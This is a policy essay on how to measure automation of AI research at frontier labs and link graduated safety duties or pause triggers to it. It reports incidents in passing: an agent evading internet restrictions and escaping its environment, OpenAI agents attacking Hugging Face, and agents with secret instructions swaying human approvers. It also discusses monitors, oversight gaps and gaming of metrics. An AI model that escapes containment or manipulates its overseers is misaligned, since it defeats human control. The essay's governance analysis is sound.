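Effort is also a weak guide to danger. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, for a total of 880,000 agent hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays. In an invented research organisation of 1,000 people, working about 20,000 days a month in total, this project would add 5.5 to that month's ratio of AI to human effort and almost double OpenAI's figure. People would still have the same control over AI research as before. Pistillo and colleagues expect such ratios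 to become bloated and unrepresentative in general.

OpenAI also reports how often its agents succeed at each type of research task, using Epoch AI's list of tasks. Unlike automation levels, these rates measure what agents can do rather than what a company lets them do. A company whose agents succeeded at 80% of experiment designs might still have people design every experiment.

Success rates are a poor basis for oversight duties, because they can rise when there may be nothing to oversee yet. They may still be the best basis available for security work that takes a long time. Companies are unlikely to hand over a type of task before agents can do it fairly reliably, so success rates should usually rise before the AI-led share does. A company could start work on isolated data centres when its agents began to succeed at tasks it still gave to people. The tasks would have to stay equally difficult,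 because a company could otherwise slow the rise by testing its agents on harder problems.

### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Asking researchers how much AI helps them takes little effort, and Chan and colleagues count staff surveys among the most straightforward measures for a company to start with. At Anthropic, the estimates have risen quickly, from a median of four times normal output in a March 2026 survey to around twelve times in informal polls that METR heard about in the autumn.

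METR distrusts such figures partly because of its own experiment. In early 2025 it let experienced open-source developers use AI on only some of their tasks, chosen at random. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the gap to inexperience with the tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share. Developers have since become so unwilling to work without AI that METR can't easily repeat the randomised trial.

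The twelvefold figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. For coding alone to make a researcher twelve times as productive, the volume of code would have to be 144 times as high as before. If it were only eight times as high, AI would have to make the other half of the job about 18 times as productive to reach the same figure. Code volume had probably risen further by the autumn, and the model could be wrong, but the polls still look too high after a modest allowance for either.

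METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic improve its survey by changing the framing of its questions, asking more people and offering finer answer options, and that it report other evidence that could serve as leading indicators. Unlike the other measures, even a well-run survey has no records behind its answers, so an auditor could confirm that 200 employees said "four times" but not that any of them was right.

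There is also no agreed way to convert productivity gains into a faster pace of progress. Kwa, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, calculates that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of around five times, and Cotra's estimate was about ten. Anthropic said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it was observing, which Redwood Research interprets as about forty times and finds very hard to believe. Depending on which figure is right, a fourfold gain in productivity could mean that a company has already doubled its pace or has barely begun to speed up.

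Surveys could still show differences between teams within a company if everyone exaggerates by a similar amount. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing safety teams with capabilities teams, since a company whose capabilities research speeds up much more than its safety research has a growing problem.

### Measured acceleration

Some researchers define automation by acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. For dangers that come from speed, such as a government having too little time to prepare, no available measure is closer to the harm than acceleration.

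A company could hardly track it from month to month, though. METR needed eleven weeks of inside access to produce one measurement, and the result depended on data that outsiders don't have. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Data from unreleased models ruled out that interpretation.

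The measure's benchmarks also become obsolete. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of published research, and had saturated it fifteen months later. METR's test of how long a task models can complete reached its upper limit with Claude Mythos Preview. A regulator that had written either test into a rule would have had to replace the test within about two years.

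Chan and colleagues propose a variant that separates better algorithms from more computing power by measuring how much less computing is needed each year to reach a fixed score. Expressed as a percentage, this reduction has little room left to rise. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, algorithms become three times as efficient, a reduction of 67%. The 27-fold gain that would double the pace of progress is a reduction of 96%. A rule should therefore use the multiple, not the percentage. This measure would also be late, since it can only be calculated by comparing finished models.

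Regulators could still use acceleration to check the faster measures. If the AI-led share doubled over a year and the pace of progress didn't change, they would have reason to think that the share included unimportant work, or that something else was holding research back.

### Measuring oversight directly

Automation matters for oversight because people may lose track of the work, so a rule could measure that loss directly. The simplest measure is the share of agents' activity that people review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. Anthropic's share was 0.0001% or less, but the two companies count different activity on different platforms, and escalating a run doesn't guarantee that a person studies it carefully.

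A schedule of duties can't easily follow the share of work that people review. If the duty is more human review, requiring more of it when the share is low is only a complicated way to set a minimum. The share also doesn't measure quality, so reviewers could double it by reading twice as many transcripts half as carefully.

The share of planted flaws that goes unnoticed is a better measure of quality. Apollo Research has tested the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers, who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss, so companies may have the least evidence about that layer. Anthropic said that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

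Pistillo and colleagues suggest the same method for important decisions. Testers would give flawed proposals from AI agents to the people who approve them, and count how many those people overrule. In one recent trial, people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it unaided, but the result gives little reason to treat a person's approval as proof that they used their own judgement.

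Comprehension audits test whether staff still understand the research they are responsible for. Each month, an auditor might pick twenty recent changes to the training process and ask the person who approved each one to explain, without AI help, what it does and what would happen if it were wrong. Independent experts would grade the answers. A person can miss a planted flaw through inattention, but someone who can't explain a change would probably miss a subtle flaw in it even with plenty of time.

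Such an audit measures the danger that oversight duties are meant to address more directly than any automation figure does. It is also slow and expensive, and it needs graders who understand the research well, most of whom work for the companies being audited. Staff would learn to prepare for it, which is useful if they prepare by studying the changes they approve.

Audit scores and miss rates work better as limits on automation than as a scale on which duties rise. A company whose reviewers missed 5% of planted flaws could delegate more work to AI, and one whose reviewers missed 40% would have to delegate less until they improved. Companies would gain from better oversight, while under a schedule based on the AI-led share they can reduce their duties only by automating less or reporting less. Independent testers would need to choose the flaws, since a company could lower its miss rate by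 planting obvious ones.

### Several measures together

Chan, Padarath and colleagues, whose paper comes mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly and that different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses. They propose fourteen, in four families:

- experiments on AI systems, such as tests of research skill and attempts to get sabotage past a company's oversight
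- surveys, both of productivity and of how people use AI in high-stakes decisions
- operational records, such as how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-written work, and how often AI systems try to subvert research
- facts about the organisation, such as the number of researchers, the uses of its computing power and the list of actions that AI systems may take without approval.

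They most want to know the "oversight gap", which is how much oversight the research needs minus how much it gets. Automation can affect both amounts. Agents that produce more code than people can read widen the gap, while monitoring tools that AI helps to build could narrow it. A high automation figure alone is therefore not enough to decide how strict the duties should be. In their example, it would be a serious concern if AI were used more in high-stakes decisions and AI-generated work also had more defects. Either finding alone would presumably be less worrying.

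The organisational measures are the easiest to audit, but some are crude. One is computing's share of all research spending, which should rise as AI replaces staff. A company that spent $9 on computing for every $1 on staff would already have a share of 90%, and that share would rise whenever it bought more chips, even if its researchers worked as before.

The table gives rough judgements of the main candidates on the five properties. Those in the last two rows are especially uncertain because no company appears to have published the figures.

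| Measure | Rises with danger | Moves early | Room to rise | Hard to game | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of research | Yes, for loss of oversight | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI's share of code | Weakly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Volume of code | Weakly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent workdays per human workday | Weakly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, once defined |
| Success rates by task type | Partly | Yes, earliest | Some | Partly | Partly |
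| Staff productivity estimates | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Measured acceleration | Yes, for speed | No | Yes | Partly | Only from inside |
| Computing that agents control | Yes | Probably | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| Missed planted flaws | Yes, for loss of oversight | Partly | Yes | If outsiders plant them | Yes |

A regulator using several of these measures would have to decide how to combine them. Averaging would be a poor choice because a company could reduce its average by lowering whichever score was easiest to change. Suppose a company scores 26 out of 100 for AI-led work, 70 for computing that agents control and 9 for missed flaws. Its average is 35, and it could reduce that without limiting its agents' control of computing power. If the highest score set the duties, the company would have to address that control, but one badly designed measure could also impose strict duties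 on a company that didn't need them.

Giving each duty its own measure probably makes the most sense. The amount of human review could follow the highest AI-led share in any line of research, and limits on agents' access could follow how much computing they control. Long security projects could start when success rates rise, and reports to governments could become more frequent as progress speeds up and as automation increases. Some of these figures would be useful to competitors, and Chan and colleagues accept that companies might share the sensitive ones only with auditors or key government officials.

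## How precise must the measurement be?

When duties depend on a measurement, any error in the measurement carries over to the duties. None of the available measures is exact. After METR's assessment, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is a good test case because the interval is wide even though METR had unusually close access. The calculations below apply it to hypothetical rules in which duties depend only on the measured pace.

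### A single line at 2

Suppose all the added duties begin at a pace of 2. A company measured at 1.9 has none of them, but its true pace might be above 2. Under a simple assumption, we can calculate the chance of that in four steps.

1. Assume that errors are proportional, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, and that they follow the usual bell curve. Logarithms turn factors into distances, so the other steps use them.
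2. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 are 0.41 and 1.03, which are 0.62 apart. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 0.62 ÷ 3.92, or 0.16.
3. The logarithm of 1.9 is 0.64 and that of 2 is 0.69. The line therefore lies 0.05 above the estimate, about a third of a standard deviation.
4. About 37% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

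The answer is sensitive to where the curve is centred. METR's interval is asymmetric even on a logarithmic scale, and its midpoint is 2.05 rather than 1.9. If the curve is centred at 2.05, the chance rises to 56%.

If METR could repeat the measurement many times with fresh data, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true pace. This is not the probability that the true pace lies in any one interval. How likely this particular company is to be over the line also depends on what one believed before the measurement. Someone who had expected a pace of 1.5, with the same uncertainty as the measurement, would combine the two into a best estimate of about 1.7 and a chance of about 7% that the company is over the line.

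The spread of 0.16 is more reliable for estimating how often a measurement of this quality would put a company with a given true pace on the wrong side of the line. A company whose true pace was 2.2 would be measured below 2 about 27% of the time, and one at 2.5 about 8% of the time.

In the private version of its August report, Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that it was below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company thought its private central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even a single-threshold rule could require companies to publish the estimate and its interval, which would be a very small burden.

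### A straight line from 1 to 3

Now suppose a company owes no added duty at a pace of 1 and the full duty at a pace of 3, and the duty rises in a straight line in between. At the estimate of 1.9, the company would owe 45% of the full duty. At the two ends of the interval, it would owe 25% and 90%.

That is still a very wide range, and a regulator would struggle to defend 45% as the right figure. The straight-line schedule handles small errors better than the single threshold does. An error of 0.1 in the pace always moves the duty by five percentage points under the straight-line schedule, while under the single threshold it usually changes nothing but occasionally switches the whole duty on or off.

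The table compares the average size of the error in a company's duty under each rule, in percentage points of the full duty, for measurements with a spread of 0.16. The error is the difference between the duty a rule assigns from the measured pace and the duty it would require at the company's true pace. The ladder adds a quarter of the full duty at each of four paces: 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.

| True pace | Single line at 2 | Ladder | Straight line |
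|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Under 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 37 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.2 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 15 | 12 |

The single line does far worse than the straight line near 2, but better below about 1.6 and above about 2.4. A regulator with a single line can tolerate a poor measurement most of the time but needs a very good one as a company approaches the line. With a graduated schedule, error does moderate damage at every level, so the measurement must always be good. The ladder and the straight line perform about equally on average, but the ladder's errors come in steps of 25 points, while most of the straight line's errors are smaller.

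The averages somewhat understate the case for graduated safeguards. Ten companies that each do 10% too little human review are probably in less danger than ten where nine do all of it and one does none. Also, the single line is accurate at 1.6 only because it requires nothing there, which was one of the main objections to it.

With the straight line, the pace must be accurate to within 0.2 to keep the duty within ten points of its correct value. METR's interval runs from 0.4 below the estimate to 0.9 above it, so it would have to be about a third as wide. Because random error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, narrowing the interval that much would take roughly ten times as much data. The data can't grow that quickly, because each new point on the trend is a finished model. Even at its current speed, Anthropic completed only three of the unreleased models in METR's analysis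 between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

The single line requires even more precision when a company is close to it. If a company's true pace is 1.9, the spread would have to fall from 0.16 to about 0.03 for a measurement to put the company on the correct side of the line 95% of the time. That would take about 26 times as much data.

A regulator could instead make the schedule less steep. If the full duty applied at a pace of 5 instead of 3, a measurement error would change the duty by half as much. But the company at 1.9 would then owe about 22% of the full duty instead of 45%, so tolerating more error would mean less protection.

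### Errors that more data won't remove

So far this section has treated the error as random noise. But a large part of the uncertainty about Anthropic's pace comes from choices about how to do the analysis, which more data would not remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices. On the straight line, those are 5% and 95% of the full duty. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, or 20% of the full duty. METR said the lower number could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

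METR acknowledged that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that members of its own team still interpreted it differently after reviewing it.

A rule would therefore have to fix the method, including which models count and which years form the baseline, before anyone knew the result. A fixed method can still be wrong, but if it is always wrong by the same factor, the trend over time will be about right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern in METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by how long people need for it. The human times are uncertain because some are based on few attempts and others on guesses. A systematic error in them as large as the differences between individual people would move the models' scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the scores' doubling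 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This was one person's reanalysis, with code mostly written by AI. Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, and testing for this bias would require more data from METR. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason to trust trends more than levels.

Measurements may also become less precise just as the duties become more important. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Saturation of Anthropic's own benchmarks would tend to make its measured pace too low.

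### Leaning towards caution

If a regulator thinks too little protection is worse than too much, it can set duties by the upper end of the interval instead of the estimate. On the straight line, the company at 1.9 would then owe 90% of the full duty instead of 45%.

The main attraction of using the upper end is that it would give companies a reason to pay for better measurement. Narrowing the interval until its upper end fell to 2.2 would cut the duty from 90% to 60%. But a company whose pace had not changed at all would owe 24% of the full duty, because the same proportional error would put its upper end at about 1.47. Under the single line, using the upper end would in effect lower the line from 2 to about 1.36.

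The company would also benefit from any method that produced a narrow interval, even one that ignored real sources of doubt. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out part of the range in its overall judgement, which went up to 3 and would have meant the full duty. A regulator would have to specify which sources of doubt the interval must account for.

A milder version uses the value that the true pace has a one-in-five chance of exceeding. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that value is about 2.2 and the duty is 59%. No calculation can settle which of these is right, because the choice depends on how much worse it is to protect too little than too much.

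Another remedy is to make each band much wider than the likely error, so that a company in the middle of a band is rarely placed in the wrong one. This works for radioactive sources, where the categories span factors of ten or more, but it works badly for the pace of progress. METR's interval covers almost a factor of two, while the whole scale from 1 to 3 covers a factor of three, so fewer than two bands of the necessary width would fit. The result would be close to a single threshold again. Wide bands would suit measures that can grow many times over, such as the volume of code or the number of agent workdays, but those are among the easiest to manipulate.

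**Lowering safeguards more slowly than raising them** protects against a reading that is too low by chance. For example, the duty could follow the highest of the last four quarterly readings, so that it rises at once but takes up to a year to fall. A company that really had slowed down would carry the heavier duty for a while. This might matter little for security, since no company would tear down an isolated data centre after one low reading.

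A less obvious drawback of the remedy is that noise alone pushes the duties up. If the true pace stayed at 1.9 and each reading had an independent error, the highest of four readings would typically be about 2.24, and the company would owe 62% of the full duty instead of 45%. The increase would be smaller in practice, because successive readings would share much of their data. The company would also have a strong reason to skip a reading it expected to be high, so the measurement dates would have to be fixed in advance.

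Banks' extra buffer for lending booms works the opposite way. Regulators raise it slowly but cut it immediately, because they want to free up lending in a crisis. AI research has no obvious equivalent of that need.

### Old figures and slow safeguards

An accurate figure can still be out of date. When the AI-led share rises by roughly four points a month, as it did at Anthropic, a quarterly figure is about 12 points too low by the time the next one arrives. Under the invented reporting schedule, a company last measured at 26% would still be reporting every 30 days when its true share had reached 38%, a level that requires a report every 13 days.

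The time it takes to produce the figure adds to the delay. If each quarterly measurement took eleven weeks, as METR's did, a figure could be more than five months out of date by the time the next one arrived. It would then be over 20 points too low, a larger error than most disputes about rating individual tasks would cause.

A measured pace can also be out of date because it is an average over a period. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers the time since October 2025. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 over that period, the average would still be 1.9, but the company's current pace would call for 90% of the full duty instead of 45%. This example is hypothetical, but METR does say its estimate might be too low, partly because of signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

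A change in method can also look like a change in what is being measured. thezvi points out that Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5 came only six weeks before METR's 1.9. Taken at face value, the straight-line duty would have risen from at least 25% to 45%, though much of the difference between the estimates is probably due to METR's use of unreleased models.

Frequent reports would solve much of this for duties that a company can change quickly, but they would not help with safeguards that take a long time to build. Suppose that a safeguard must be ready when AI leads 50% of the research, and that the share rises by 25 points every six months. If the safeguard takes one month to put in place, work must start when the share is about 46%. If it takes six months, work must start at 25%, and if it takes a year, at zero. If it takes two years, as many of the most important safeguards probably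 do, work must start a year before AI leads any of the research.

For these safeguards, the current level matters much less than the forecast, which depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The table extends Anthropic's rise from about 1% in February to 26% in August 2026 both as a straight line and as an S-curve, which starts slowly, is steepest in the middle and flattens as it approaches 100%.

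| Forecast of the AI-led share | After 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 51% | 76% |
| S-curve | 53% | 92% | Over 99% |

Both curves pass through the same two points, so two measurements can't distinguish between them. A third curve, in which the share is multiplied by the same factor each month, would pass 100% within three months, which is impossible. The work that AI hasn't yet taken over may be harder, in which case the first two forecasts are too high.

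Asking people for a forecast is no safer. In a survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 by March 2025 and 2 by March 2026. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. Growth at the same rate would give about 3.1, so they expected it to slow. METR was also sceptical of the size of the answers. A duty based on these forecasts would be lower than one based on the trend, and the survey doesn't show which would be more accurate.

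The errors in a forecast can still be small enough to act on. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and has the same errors that ErnestScribbler found. An error in its present level by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date it reaches a given threshold by about five months. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the date by about two and a half months over a two-year forecast. Even combined, these shifts are much shorter than the two years the safeguard would take. The bigger risk is that the trend changes, which neither error accounts for.

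A sensible rule would therefore require a company to order, in stages, the safeguards that take a long time to build. The company could begin with planning and design, which are cheap to abandon, and commit to construction only if the next two or three measurements stayed near the forecast. Someone other than the company would have to make the forecast, or at least check it afterwards, because a low forecast postpones the company's most expensive duties.

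### The cost of measuring often

METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. That comes to around 27 person-weeks, not counting Anthropic's own staff time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Doing this every quarter would occupy the same team for 44 weeks of the year at a single company. Producing a result every month would take three overlapping teams, or seven to eight people. This would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. Finding qualified people who don't already work for an AI company would be harder.

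Spending less on measurement can make it less reliable. When METR tried to follow up its early 2025 trial with software developers, it cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) concluded that the lower pay helped skew which developers and tasks were in the study. Its records of time spent were also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once, and people at AI companies probably now do much of their work this way. Based on conversations with participants, METR believed that AI was speeding them up more than before, but it considered its new data very weak evidence of how much.

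Chan and colleagues rate the number of researchers, the division of computing power and computing's share of spending as relatively straightforward for a company to track. Records of how researchers spend their time take somewhat more effort. The most laborious measures of oversight are studies that look back at how well it caught mistakes.

A company could make a quick estimate of automation from its logs every month, and an outside team could carry out a full assessment once or twice a year to correct it. If the team found that the monthly estimates were five points too low, the company would raise its current estimate by five points and make up any duties it had missed. New errors in the monthly estimates could go unnoticed until the next full assessment, so full assessments would need to become more frequent as automation sped up.

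## Without a line to cross, what would trigger a pause?

A graduated schedule never forbids the next step, so even a company that measured its automation perfectly could go on to hand all of its research to AI. Under the invented reporting schedule, a company at 50% automation reports about every six days. At 60% it reports about every three days, and it may continue to 70% if it can produce the reports. Each step is only slightly more demanding than the one before, so the company never has to stop.

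A regulator could make the duties so expensive that further automation became unprofitable, but the stopping point would then depend on the company's profits instead of the danger. Suppose the duties that come with each additional percentage point of automation cost $1 million a month at the start, and that this cost doubles every ten points, reaching $32 million at 50% and $64 million at 60%. A company that gained $50 million a month from each extra point would stop at about 56%, while one that gained $200 million would stop at about 76%. More capable models would probably make each extra point more valuable, so the company would automate further just as its agents became harder to control.

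### Why a line is easier to keep

A company deciding whether to pause will usually have an expensive training run under way and rivals close behind. If it sets a threshold beforehand, it can weigh the downsides of pausing while they are still distant, and outsiders can see if it breaks its commitment.

Lines also help rivals stop together. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such obvious choices focal points. He later argued that two enemies at war can keep to "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

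On a sliding scale, AI companies willing to stop if their rivals did would have no obvious place to do so, since 43% automation is no more natural a stopping point than 47%. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, it said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. A clear line would make that easier to show.

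However, the obvious lines for AI research lie at the two ends of the scale. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei calling self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have used AI for years on unremarkable jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, AI models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have already passed the first point, and it may be too late to stop once they reach the second.

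A line in the middle would be arbitrary, but it could still work if it were well publicised and enough companies or governments adopted it. The voting age of 18 is also arbitrary, yet everyone knows it because the law sets it.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwires" for capabilities that should trigger strong and possibly costly protections, with a delay to deployment or development if the protections aren't ready. It proposes six, including the ability to automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. To qualify, a capability must carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.

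Karnofsky's other main test was that the protections should be hard to provide. If easy measures would do, he saw no need for a conditional promise, because companies could adopt them as soon as the risk seemed even somewhat plausible. This test helps show which duties need a line. Reports and extra monitoring are easy enough to begin early and expand, while stopping a training run is costly enough that a company will put it off unless something forces the decision. But Karnofsky deliberately did not address who would enforce a tripwire, and enforcement was the weakest part of the 2026 promises.

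### What slowed companies down in 2026

Anthropic once had such a line, an unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced the pledge with a promise to delay only if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong safety argument. Amodei describes the leading American laboratories as rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply. A written line therefore doesn't guarantee a pause either, at least when the company that set it can also remove it.

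OpenAI stopped work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

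A threshold did play some part in August, but it concerned cyberattacks, not AI research. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Because the incident and the threshold came within weeks of each other, it's impossible to say whether the threshold alone would have made OpenAI pause.

OpenAI paused in September because an agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet, not because of any measure of automation. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this was impossible and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the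 gap was closed and had tested the system further.

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its slowdown in November. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to harden the security around the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, and said Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it was better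 at flagging misuse.

Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met twenty days before Amodei announced the delay. The two may be connected, though that isn't the reason he gave. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a social media post claiming that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The public statements don't contain enough detail to rule out that claim.

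In these cases, companies stopped because a safeguard had failed or because their managers thought the safeguards weren't good enough for what came next. None stopped because its measured automation had reached a particular value. These are only a few voluntary decisions at two companies, but they suggest that a trigger tied to the state of the safeguards would be closer to how companies already make such decisions than one tied to the level of automation.

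### Stopping when the safeguards fall short

A graduated schedule can trigger a pause. At each level of automation m, it requires an amount D(m) of each duty. If S is the amount the company provides, the rule can require work to stop whenever S is less than D(m) and to resume once S catches up. The level of automation at which work must stop therefore depends on the quality of the company's safeguards.

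Suppose, for example, that AI may lead a% of a company's research only if the company's reviewers miss no more than (60 − a)% of the flaws that testers plant. At 26% automation, they may miss 34%, so a company whose reviewers miss 25% is well within the limit. If AI's share then rises by four points a month and the reviewers don't improve, the company reaches the limit a little over two months later, at 35%. If their miss rate falls by one point a month, it reaches the limit after three months, at 38%. From then on, it could keep raising AI's share by four points a month only if the miss rate also fell by four points a month.

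Even that couldn't last, because a miss rate can't fall below zero. At 60%, the rule permits no misses, which no real team of reviewers could achieve, so the schedule has an unwritten hard stop. A regulator would have to change the formula to move it.

The example also shows how a schedule can control speed, since automation can't rise faster than the safeguards improve. In September, before Anthropic's delay, Amodei made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

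A rule would also have to define what "stop" means. A company that has automated 40% of its AI research, but whose reviewers can oversee only 35%, could hand five percentage points of that work back to people. Handing work back would help much less if the company fell short on security, because a thief could still take the model's weights. In that case the company should probably not train a more valuable model until it can protect it.

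OpenAI proposes a trigger of this kind at each of a series of fixed capability thresholds, which companies would not go beyond until they had demonstrated sufficient safeguards. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, it would test mainly whether people can still monitor the model. The thresholds would depend on how capable a model is rather than how much of the research it does.

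### Would anyone stop over a small shortfall?

Suppose the permitted miss rate is 21% and a company's reviewers miss 22%. If any shortfall halts the research, the cliff effect returns, and a difference of one percentage point could stop the company's most valuable project.

The regulator couldn't be sure that the one-point change was real. If testers plant 100 flaws and reviewers miss 22, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Measuring it to within one point either way would take about 6,600 planted flaws. A regulator would therefore have to allow some tolerance, and companies would soon treat the edge of that tolerance as the limit. The problem would be worse if inspectors compared each result with the previous one instead of with the schedule, because forgiving a one-point decline every quarter would add up to ten points in two and a half years. American bank regulators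 were also slow to act on gradual capital shortfalls, and acted reliably only when the law required them to close the bank.

OpenAI's September pause is evidence that companies don't excuse every shortfall. But that failure was plain, because the safety case depended on the agent being unable to reach the internet, and the agent had reached it. Nobody had to decide how much access was too much. Security duties, such as isolating the machines that hold the weights, also tend to be either met or unmet. The shortfall trigger would probably work best for duties that increase in large steps and worst for those that can increase gradually, such as quotas for human review.

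A company that judges its own safeguards can also overstate how good they are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that is hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". A company may have innocent reasons for keeping a legal document narrow, but a rule to pause when safeguards fall short would do little if it applied only to that document.

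The loosest trigger, a change of belief about safety, is already in use. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say there what evidence would change his mind, and thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find out in time.

Two changes would make small shortfalls harder to excuse. The first is to start with a mild response. Any shortfall could freeze the AI-led share of research at its current level. The company would then have 30 days to fix the problem before it had to hand work back to people, and training would stop only if that step also failed. Regulators would be more willing to order a freeze than a halt over a small gap. The freeze would have to start immediately, or a company raising its AI-led share by four percentage points a month would add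 another four during the 30 days.

The other change is to put the burden of proof on the company. Karnofsky similarly recommended that developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that a model has a dangerous capability, and act accordingly, once it does well on the hardest practical tests for it. By the same reasoning, a company that couldn't show its safeguards were sufficient would count as falling short. Otherwise it would have a reason not to test them.

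### A wait before each new model helps build the next

The alternative is to leave the graduated duties in place and add hard triggers on top of them. Amodei's November essay contains two.

One proposal is a waiting period for new models. Congress would bar companies from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for a fixed time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could later lengthen it substantially. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to Hot Air's summary, the plan would probably include narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety.

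The wait doesn't depend on any measure of automation, so it avoids most of the problems with measurement. It would apply equally to a company where AI led 5% of the research and one where it led 95%. It also limits how often a company can use each new model to help build the next, to at most about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait or about six with a 60-day wait.

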